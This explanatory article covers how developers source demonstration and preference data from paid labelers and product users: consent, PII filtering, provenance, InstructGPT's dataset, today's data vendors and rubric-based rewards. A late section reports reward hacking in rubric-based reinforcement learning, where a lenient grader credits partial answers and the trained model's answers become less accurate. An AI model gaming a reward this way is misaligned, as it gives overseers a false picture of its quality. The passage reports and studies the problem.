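# Collecting Instruction-Tuning Data from Paid Labelers and Product Users: Sourcing, Consent and Provenance

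## What are demonstration and preference data, and who supplies them?

Instruction tuning is further training that gets a language model to do what a prompt asks. A prompt is the text a person sends to the model. The training data consists of *demonstrations*, each of which pairs a prompt with an example of the wanted response. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, distinguishes this from preference training, which adds *preference data*, a record of which of two or more responses a person judged better.

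Two main groups supply this data. Paid labelers, usually independent contractors, write prompts and responses or judge a model's responses. Users of products such as ChatGPT supply data through ordinary use, because the company that develops the model may store their prompts and ratings and train on them.

### Why a pretrained model does not follow instructions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a language model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After enough text, "right", "around" and "back" all become likely guesses.

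A pretrained model treats an instruction as more text to continue. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern, while an instruction-tuned model answers that it is Paris. Lambert also compares how two real models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both gave George W. Bush's name. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, added only the dates of Bush's two terms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced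 the InstructGPT models, attributes the difference to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. Mechanically it is close to pretraining. Developers put each demonstration into a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and continue with the same loss, the number that measures how badly the model predicted and that training tries to lower. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

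$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token after reading the prompt and the response so far. The sum covers the response only. Lambert calls this prompt masking: the model reads the user's text but gets no training signal for predicting it, so it learns to write replies and not to write users' questions. Masking is no privacy measure, though. If a labeler copies a name from the prompt into the reply, the name becomes one of the tokens the model learns to produce.

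A small amount of human work shapes how a model answers every user, but researchers disagree about how much demonstrations teach it. In its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. The paper *LIMA* went further and proposed that a fairly small set of examples is enough, because alignment is largely a matter of style. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but points out that the gains do not always carry over to harder skills and that training after pretraining now takes a growing share of the computing budget.

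### One record, from chat to training

In an invented example, a tenant asks a chat assistant for a polite email to her landlord, Daniel Marsh, about the boiler at 14 Mill Lane, which has been off for nine days. The developer keeps the exchange in a user log, a record of prompts, replies and any ratings, and the tenant's settings permit training. Some weeks later, the developer takes her prompt from the log and sends it to a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers and sells their output. The vendor assigns the prompt to a labeler.

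The labeler has never met the tenant and doesn't know whether she is on good terms with Marsh, or whether she wants the email to mention her legal rights, which might harm the relationship. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt and to skip very unclear prompts. They acknowledged that a labeler's interpretation could differ from what the user meant. In this case, the labeler writes six polite sentences asking Marsh for a repair date. The prompt and the email together form a demonstration, which is used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

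The developer also runs the prompt through its current model twice. Reply A is short and friendly and offers two times for a visit. Reply B is longer and threatens to withhold the rent. A second labeler, working from written instructions or a rubric (a list of grading criteria), prefers A. Interfaces often let labelers rate how strongly they prefer one reply, and Lambert describes five- and eight-point scales. But reward-model training commonly uses only which reply the labeler preferred.

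The labeler would have picked the better reply even if both had been poor, and Lambert notes that a model can learn from such pairs too. Comparison is popular because people find it far easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

| Part of the record | In this case | Who made it | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request, with Marsh's name and the address | The tenant | With the demonstration and with the comparison |
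| Response | The six-sentence email; replies A and B | The first labeler; the model | The email in SFT; A and B in reward-model training |
| Judgement | A is better than B | The second labeler | Reward-model training |

### What the reward model does with a choice

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered so that it returns a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r_w$ for the score of the reply the labeler chose (the winner) and $r_l$ for the score of the other (the loser). The probability that a judge prefers the winner is then

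$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$ gives the shorter form. Training looks for the parameters that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all comparisons,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

with the natural logarithm. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1. It gives the labeler's choice of A a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeler chosen B, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Scores of 12 and 11 would yield the same figures, since only the gap counts. With equal scores the loss is 0.69 whichever reply the labeler picks.

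The same formula gives the size of the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1-P)$, so the correction to the scores is 0.27 when the labeler agrees with the model and 0.73 when the labeler disagrees. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as an expected one. The model learns from these corrections, but they also mean that a careless click does more damage than its share of the dataset suggests.

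The developer then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. The assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike SFT, which trains the model token by token towards one fixed reply, reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also steers the model away from bad ones. It needs prompts but no labeler to write or judge the answers, so the tenant's message could enter training a third time.

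The scores are a proxy for the labelers' taste. Nobody asked the tenant which email she would have sent, or Marsh which he would have liked to receive. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its procedure fits the model to the preferences of its labelers and the researchers who instruct them, with no guarantee that any broader group shares those preferences.

### The people with a stake in the record

The tenant wanted an email and got one. Her landlord was not part of the conversation and has no reason to know it happened, yet his name is in the file. The labelers want fair pay and may want to know what they are helping to build. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the privacy campaign group Privacy International, distinguishes general labelers from experts, such as doctors and lawyers who check work in their own field, and reports that workers often do not know who the client is. The vendor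 wants to protect its product, and according to Lambert, standard contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. The developer wants a better model and decides what goes into it.

These roles can overlap. The tenant could have done the second labeler's job by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two replies on her screen. Lambert reproduces an example of such a choice from ChatGPT. A model could have done the first labeler's job. Lambert reports that synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, has largely replaced human writing for demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It has replaced human work less clearly for preference data, and leading developers still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage.

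Recent disclosures under the European Union's AI Act show the same mixture. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists individual users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, data from vendors, work commissioned from experienced professionals, and synthetic data from the company's earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", users' chats and coding sessions, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. Neither company gives each source's share, so an outsider cannot work out how much of either model's behaviour comes from labelers and how much from customers.

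### The vocabulary of consent and origin

Marsh's name is personally identifiable information (PII). NIST, the United States' standards institute, defines this in its glossary entry *PII* as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information. For example, the fact that a boiler has been off for nine days identifies nobody until someone combines it with an address.

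*Opt-in* means that a developer uses data only after the person agrees, and *opt-out* means that it uses the data until the person objects. OpenAI says its use of ChatGPT conversations is subject to opt-outs. Anthropic says it may train on a chat if the user allows it or sends feedback, which can be as little as a thumbs rating. Both arrangements give the choice to the account holder, so Marsh has no setting to change. OpenAI does let people in certain jurisdictions object to the processing of their personal information, but he would first have to find out about the email.

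A *legal basis* is the justification, such as consent or legitimate interests, that European data protection law requires for using personal data. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for the personal information in its training data, so its legal case for using the landlord email would not depend on consent from the tenant, let alone from Marsh.

*Provenance* is the record of who made a piece of data, how, when, and under what permissions. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For the landlord email, that would mean the tenant's settings on the day she wrote, any edits the developer made to her prompt, the instructions each labeler worked from,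 and the terms of the vendor's contract.

The main questions about this data are who made it, what they agreed to, and whether anyone can check. Somebody at the developer or the vendor could probably answer all three for the landlord email, but people outside have much less information. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, observes that companies with proprietary models usually share basics such as the size of the training corpus and its main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Developers can also let anyone download a model's parameters without publishing its data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods. The official summaries have helped only a little so far. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an evaluation of Anthropic's summary by the AI Accountability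 Lab in Dublin, found that the company described its training data mostly in general terms and did not list the services from which it had collected user data.

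## How did OpenAI build the InstructGPT dataset from labelers and API users?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported how many of InstructGPT's prompts came from labelers and how many from customers, which OpenAI has not done for its 2026 models. They also described how they collected and filtered the prompts and chose the labelers. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that updated versions of InstructGPT, trained on the same human feedback, had become the default models on its API, which lets developers send prompts to a model from their own software.

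### Labelers wrote the first prompts

OpenAI wanted to train on instructions, but its customers rarely sent any to GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT. GPT-3 continued text, so people gave it text to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a prompt with the heading "indie movie ideas:" followed by two ideas. A typical prompt for InstructGPT looks more like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Customers had little reason to write such prompts until a model could follow them, but OpenAI needed the prompts to train that model.

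OpenAI asked labelers to write three kinds of prompts. For "plain" prompts, labelers invented any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to judge the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets marked positive or negative. "User-based" prompts drew on applications to the API's waitlist, in which people had explained how they wanted to use the model. One labeler read a list of applications and turned them into vague tasks without identifying details, and labelers then wrote prompts to match. Ouyang and colleagues describe notifying later users of the models but don't mention notifying these applicants.

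OpenAI could make several training examples from each few-shot prompt a labeler wrote. For example, an instruction with five labeled tweets could become five training examples, each with four tweets as worked examples and the remaining one for the model to answer. OpenAI used the labelers' prompts to train the first InstructGPT model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and released that model in beta in January 2021.

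### Collecting prompts from the Playground

Customers began sending instructions once they had a model that followed them. OpenAI collected these from the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. Every time users switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert warned them that OpenAI could use their prompts to train future versions. The company also posted a message in its Slack channel for developers.

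OpenAI left out production traffic, the prompts that customers' own software sent, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. A developer typing on OpenAI's website can read an alert there, but people using that developer's app never visit the site.

Even in the Playground, only the person typing saw the notice. If a developer building a tool for tenants had pasted in the request about the boiler at 14 Mill Lane to see how the model would handle it, the tenant and her landlord would not have seen the notice.

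The Playground's users were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist it had seeded with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks. About 96 percent of the dataset was in English.

OpenAI then removed near-duplicate prompts by looking for ones that shared a long opening, since a developer testing a template may send the same opening many times with a different review or article pasted in at the end. It also limited how many prompts it kept from each source. The limit is 200 per user ID in the paper's main text, but roughly 200 per organization in the appendix. A company with ten accounts could therefore contribute up to 2,000 prompts under the first limit, but only about 200 under the second.

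Developers still have to deal with repeated prompt templates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers started synthetic conversations from real prompts in WildChat, a dataset of user queries. They found clusters of prompts built on similar templates and kept at most three identical prompts from each.

OpenAI divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in more than one set. If a customer's template had appeared in both the training and test sets, the model could have scored well just by learning that template.

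### Who saw the private details?

OpenAI filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information (PII), but its two accounts of the filter differ. In the paper's appendix, Ouyang and colleagues write that they filtered out prompts containing PII, which suggests that they discarded those prompts whole. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that human annotators removed PII from all prompts before adding them to the training set, which suggests that they edited the prompts instead. Under the first reading, OpenAI would have dropped the boiler request, and under the second it would have kept the request without the landlord's name and address.

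The announcement shows that people read the prompts with private details still in them. Ouyang and colleagues do not say who those people were, or whether the labelers who wrote and ranked responses received the prompts before or after filtering. They mention no PII filter for the validation and test prompts, which labelers also read, or for the API prompts used in a ranking test to screen job candidates.

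Ouyang and colleagues don't give an error rate for the filter either. In a checklist attached to the conference version, they wrote that "PII was removed" and confirmed that they were not releasing the dataset, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's annotators removed all the PII. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) examined about 12,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The dataset's publishers had done their best to remove every conversation containing PII, yet Yu and colleagues found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. OpenAI's annotators may have been more thorough, but nobody has shown that they were. Yu and colleagues also point out that removing PII by hand exposes it to whoever removes it.

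### How much of the data came from users?

OpenAI sorted the prompts into three training sets, one for each stage. API users supplied a small share of the demonstration prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts.

| Training set | Labelers' prompts | Users' prompts | Total | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (demonstrations) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model (rankings) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 80% |
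| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 100% |

The 11 percent understates users' contribution to the demonstrations. Many of the labelers' 11,295 prompts reuse a few-shot instruction with different worked examples. These prompts averaged 437 tokens, but the responses to them averaged only 38, compared with 88 for responses to users' prompts. Multiplying the average response lengths by the number of prompts, including those in the validation sets, shows that about 22 percent of the demonstration text answers users' prompts. The demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, which is probably shorter than *War and Peace*.

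Each customer in the reinforcement-learning set contributed about six prompts on average, which implies roughly 5,200 customers. They outnumbered the labelers by more than a hundred to one, but they supplied only prompts, which determined the tasks the model trained on but not what counted as a good answer.

### From one ranking to 36 comparisons

To collect preference data faster, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains

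$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. For example, a labeler who ranks A above B, B above C and C above D has also put A above C and D, and B above D. Across 33,207 prompts, this comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties.

These comparisons are not independent. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a labeler who misjudges one response can get eight comparisons wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them separately, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new ones less well. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them:

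$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Because the loss is averaged over these pairs, a prompt with nine responses carries no more weight than one with four. The method also saves computation, since the reward model processes each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in.

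To limit costs, OpenAI usually had only one labeler make each comparison. The 36 comparisons produced by ranking nine responses therefore usually reflect one person's opinion.

### Hiring and screening the labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time.

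Users' prompts could be unpleasant to work with. Labelers marked 6.9 percent of the prompts in the reward-model training set as sensitive, compared with 0.9 percent in the SFT set, which labelers had mostly written themselves. "Sensitive" here covers anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. OpenAI wanted people who would notice such material and respond to it well, so it gave candidates a screening test:

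- **Flagging:** Candidates marked sensitive prompts and responses. OpenAI looked for at least 75 percent agreement with its researchers.
- **Ranking:** Candidates ranked several responses to prompts from the API, with the same 75 percent target.
- **Writing:** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. Researchers rated the answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.
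- **Self-assessment:** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used these answers to assemble a team with broad coverage.

These cutoffs were soft, and researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results. The 75 percent target was fairly demanding, because the labelers OpenAI hired went on to agree with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

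Since the test rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers, it could have selected labelers whose preferences matched the researchers' but few other people's. OpenAI checked this with a second group of labelers who had not taken the test and had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. This suggests that the screening did not cause the preference for InstructGPT, though the second group came from the same vendors and, like the first, judged answers to other people's questions.

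### The results

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points, on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

GPT-3 did better when OpenAI put text before each prompt to steer it towards following instructions, but InstructGPT still won 71 percent of the time. Two of the researchers had held a contest to find that text, each experimenting for an hour, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. Customers had also written the test prompts with InstructGPT in mind, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

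OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with models trained on two public datasets, FLAN and T0. This comparison bears more directly on where prompts should come from. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes how FLAN was made from 62 existing research datasets, using templates to rewrite the examples as instructions. T0 is a similar collection. OpenAI fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 percent of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 percent.

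Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers design public datasets around tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of what API customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Second, public datasets struggle to match the variety of requests that real users make. In a talk, Long Ouyang said he suspected that variety also explained why the model could handle some basic coding even though none of the labelers were programmers, according to Andresen's (2022) summary for Scale AI, *OpenAI's InstructGPT*.

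### Did real prompts make the difference?

These comparisons alone cannot establish that, because InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 models in its answers and training method as well as its prompts. Labelers wrote the answers for the purpose, and the training added a reward model and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's SFT model helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the training method because, like FLAN and T0, it learned only from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report that FLAN won 29.8 percent of comparisons against the SFT model and T0 won 26.8 percent. Labelers therefore preferred the model trained on OpenAI's data to FLAN about 70 percent of the time, even though the training methods were broadly the same. The full InstructGPT model won 73.4 percent of the time against the SFT model, so the later training stages helped too.

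The Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate of how much each step contributed. A 70.2 percent win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.86, and 73.4 percent to a gap of 1.02, so changing the data and adding the later stages seem to have mattered about equally. The estimate is rough because the two gaps together imply that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87 percent of the time, while the actual figure was 78 percent.

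This supports the claim that OpenAI's data suited its customers better, but it is weak evidence of the value of *users'* prompts. Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts in the SFT set. The SFT model may have beaten FLAN because of the answers in its training data, which came from the same team of labelers that judged the comparison. Users supplied most of the prompts in the later stages, but the training method also changed in those stages.

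Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned copies of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 180,000 prompts from different sources and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write all the answers, so only the prompts differed. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses to 800 other prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The model trained on real Chatbot Arena prompts beat the model trained on FLAN prompts 68.9 percent of the time.

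That is good evidence for Ouyang and colleagues' explanation, although the test prompts came from the same site as the real training prompts. It shows the benefit of training a model on the kind of request it will later receive. Models for other purposes might need different prompts.

Yu and colleagues also tried synthetic prompts. They fine-tuned a model on the real prompts, using a method that limits any single prompt's influence on the result, and had it generate a million imitations. They selected 180,000 whose mix of topics resembled the real set. A model trained on these beat the FLAN model 67.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the model trained on real prompts. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, real and synthetic prompts again performed about equally, and FLAN prompts did worse.

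So a developer may not need to train its assistant on users' exact words or show them to labelers, but it still needs users' prompts to make the imitations. The same is true of *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns real user queries into templates for generating synthetic training data on a large scale.

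## Who supplies instruction data now, and what are they asked to produce?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the work of about 40 contractors. By early 2026, the data vendor Mercor had around 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week by its own count, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026). The feature, written for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Developers now buy grading criteria from data vendors as well as prompts and answers, and OpenAI has asked contractors for files from their real jobs.

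### Five datasets from 2022 to 2024

In the two years after InstructGPT, organizations tried collecting data from several kinds of contributors. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers usually picked the more helpful reply, but they picked the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour.

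Meta ran a larger programme, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*. Its annotators wrote a prompt, compared replies from two versions of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, so the data kept up with the model as it improved. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved the effort into comparisons, because it found the model's own answers were often as good as its annotators'.

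Other groups wanted data that anyone could use. Databricks, a software company, asked its employees to write prompts and answers without help from generative AI, and released the results in *Free Dolly* (2023). For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), volunteers played both the user and the assistant and rated one another's messages. For *Aya Dataset* (2024), Singh, Vargus and colleagues recruited fluent speakers of 65 languages to write new examples and correct existing ones.

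| Dataset | Contributors | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | About 170,000 comparisons released |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Paid annotators | 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons |
| Dolly, 2023 | More than 5,000 Databricks employees | About 15,000 demonstrations |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages in 35 languages |
| Aya, 2024 | 2,997 contributors in 119 countries | 204,114 demonstrations in 65 languages |

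Meta collected about eight times as many comparisons as Anthropic released, and kept them private. The volunteer projects collected less data, but they covered languages that were rare in InstructGPT's data. None of the five took its prompts from chat product logs, so contributors had to imagine what a user might ask. This is a weakness if Yu and colleagues are right about the value of real prompts.

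### The vendors and the people they recruit

Developers now find many of their labelers through vendors such as Scale AI (which runs the Outlier platform), Surge AI, Turing, Mercor and Handshake. Investors have valued Surge at $25 billion, Mercor at $10 billion and Turing at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's founders started it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, but changed course because so many AI developers were asking for professionals who could produce training data. Handshake, a job-search platform for people early in their careers, began connecting its users with this work in 2025.

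Dzieza writes that about half a dozen AI companies buy data in bulk from the vendors, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of Mercor.

Recruitment has spread well beyond programmers and doctors. Dzieza found advertisements for chefs, private investigators, police sergeants and an expert in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Handshake has sought agents and business managers of artists and athletes to evaluate model output in their field, and told them they needed no experience with AI. Experts are still a minority on some platforms. They make up 30 percent of participants on the British platform Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

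Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but it gives no time period, and the number may include many who signed up and did little work. Mercor reports 30,000 people a week, which is a better guide to activity.

Many of these people take the work because they have lost other work, in some cases to AI. One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, had left journalism for content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. She came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour.

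### What the work pays

Pay rates depend heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from PYMNTS, Dzieza, Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, and an interview with Mercor's chief executive, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
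| Poetry | $150 | Conversations with Tyler |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Research questions, answers and evaluation materials | $50–$60 | Mercor |
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

The high rates are unusual. On December 5, 2026, the median advertised rate was $50 an hour across 3,262 listings on 49 platforms, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners. That category covers many different jobs, so these figures don't show that Volga Partners pays a twelfth as much as Surge for the same task.

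A $50 rate is close to an ordinary professional wage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of how well models do professional work, priced tasks from 44 occupations at those occupations' median wages. The average task took 404 minutes and cost $361, or about $54 an hour. But the advertised rate alone doesn't determine what contractors earn, because Mercor's listing offers 10 to 20 hours a week and contractors may go unpaid while they wait for tasks. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined it.

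### How a task moves from developer to reviewer

A developer orders data from a vendor, often for tasks its model does badly. The vendor recruits and screens people, gives the project a codename and normally refers to the developer only as "the client". One worker, Katya, had an interview with an AI called Melvin and a background check before she joined hundreds of others on a project. They wrote prompts, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

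Vendors can also split up these jobs. Some of the people Dzieza interviewed wrote rubrics, while others graded the rubrics or used them to grade a model's answers. Some wrote only the ideal response, known as a "golden output". Others wrote every step they took to reach it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model could learn the reasoning as well as the answer.

Sometimes the developer wants only prompts that its model cannot handle, which workers call "stumpers". These are hard to write because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may still give a traveller a route that changes between train lines that don't connect.

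To create more realistic stumpers, Mercor has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play an office. They invent a company, such as a mining firm considering opening data centers, and write a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts for it. A second team then looks for tasks at the company that the model fails, and writes the rubrics and golden outputs for them.

Reviewing can take a lot of labor. Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions between rounds. But OpenAI built GDPval as a public test, and vendors may review ordinary training tasks less thoroughly.

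### Why developers buy rubrics

According to Dzieza, developers turned to rubrics when progress seemed to be slowing. Training on people's judgements had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Rubrics are meant to give models similar feedback on work that no program can check.

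Suppose a vendor hires a housing lawyer to write a rubric for a harder version of the tenant's request, in which she also asks whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. The lawyer assigns 5 points for warning her that this could put her tenancy at risk, 3 for drafting an email that asks for a repair date, and 2 for advising her to keep copies of her messages. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, turn such a list into a reward by dividing the points earned by the points available:

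$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A response that gives the warning and drafts the email, but forgets the advice about copies, earns

$$r = \frac{5 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.8$$

The lawyer never sees that response, because a second model checks the assistant's answers against the rubric during reinforcement learning. The rubric replaces a reward model trained on comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers for each of their 20,000 medical prompts, or 320,000 answers in a single pass through the data, which is far too many for doctors to grade during training. The second model can use one rubric to score any number of new answers, whereas a golden output gives the assistant only one answer to copy.

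Rubrics can also penalize mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version in which a response earns points for avoiding a fault. If the lawyer adds 4 points for not inventing a law, the same response scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86, when it invents nothing and 8 out of 14, or 0.57, when it does. A blank page would also earn those 4 points, for a score of 0.29.

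### Do the experts have to write the rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| A model rates each response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
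| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics beat demonstrations by 14.4 points, but most of that gain probably has little to do with rubrics, because having a model rate responses against a reference answer beat demonstrations by 11.3 points. The test also used rubrics for scoring, which may have favoured models trained on them.

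The bottom two rows matter more for the vendors. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Without the reference answers, the score fell by 3.9 points. So the expert's knowledge was useful, but the expert did not need to write the rubric. Scale AI sells expert data, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

A rubric also has to remain reliable when a model is trained to maximize its score. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, used GPT-4o-mini to grade responses during training and checked its decisions with three stronger models. All three rejected 39 percent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in the medical run, and 65 percent by the end. The most common error was giving full credit when only part of a requirement was met. For example, if the lawyer's criterion had asked for a repair date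 and two possible times for a visit, this error would mean accepting the date alone.

A stronger grader kept the medical figure between 15 and 21 percent, but it could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Model judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the version from before training when they did not. Training had made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Doctors' judgments would be stronger evidence, but this result gives developers a reason to pay someone who knows what a checklist has left out.

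### Work files from past jobs

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* recounts that the companies wanted the actual document, spreadsheet or code, together with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction. They preferred work that had taken hours or days. Contractors had to remove personal and confidential details before uploading, and OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for doing so.

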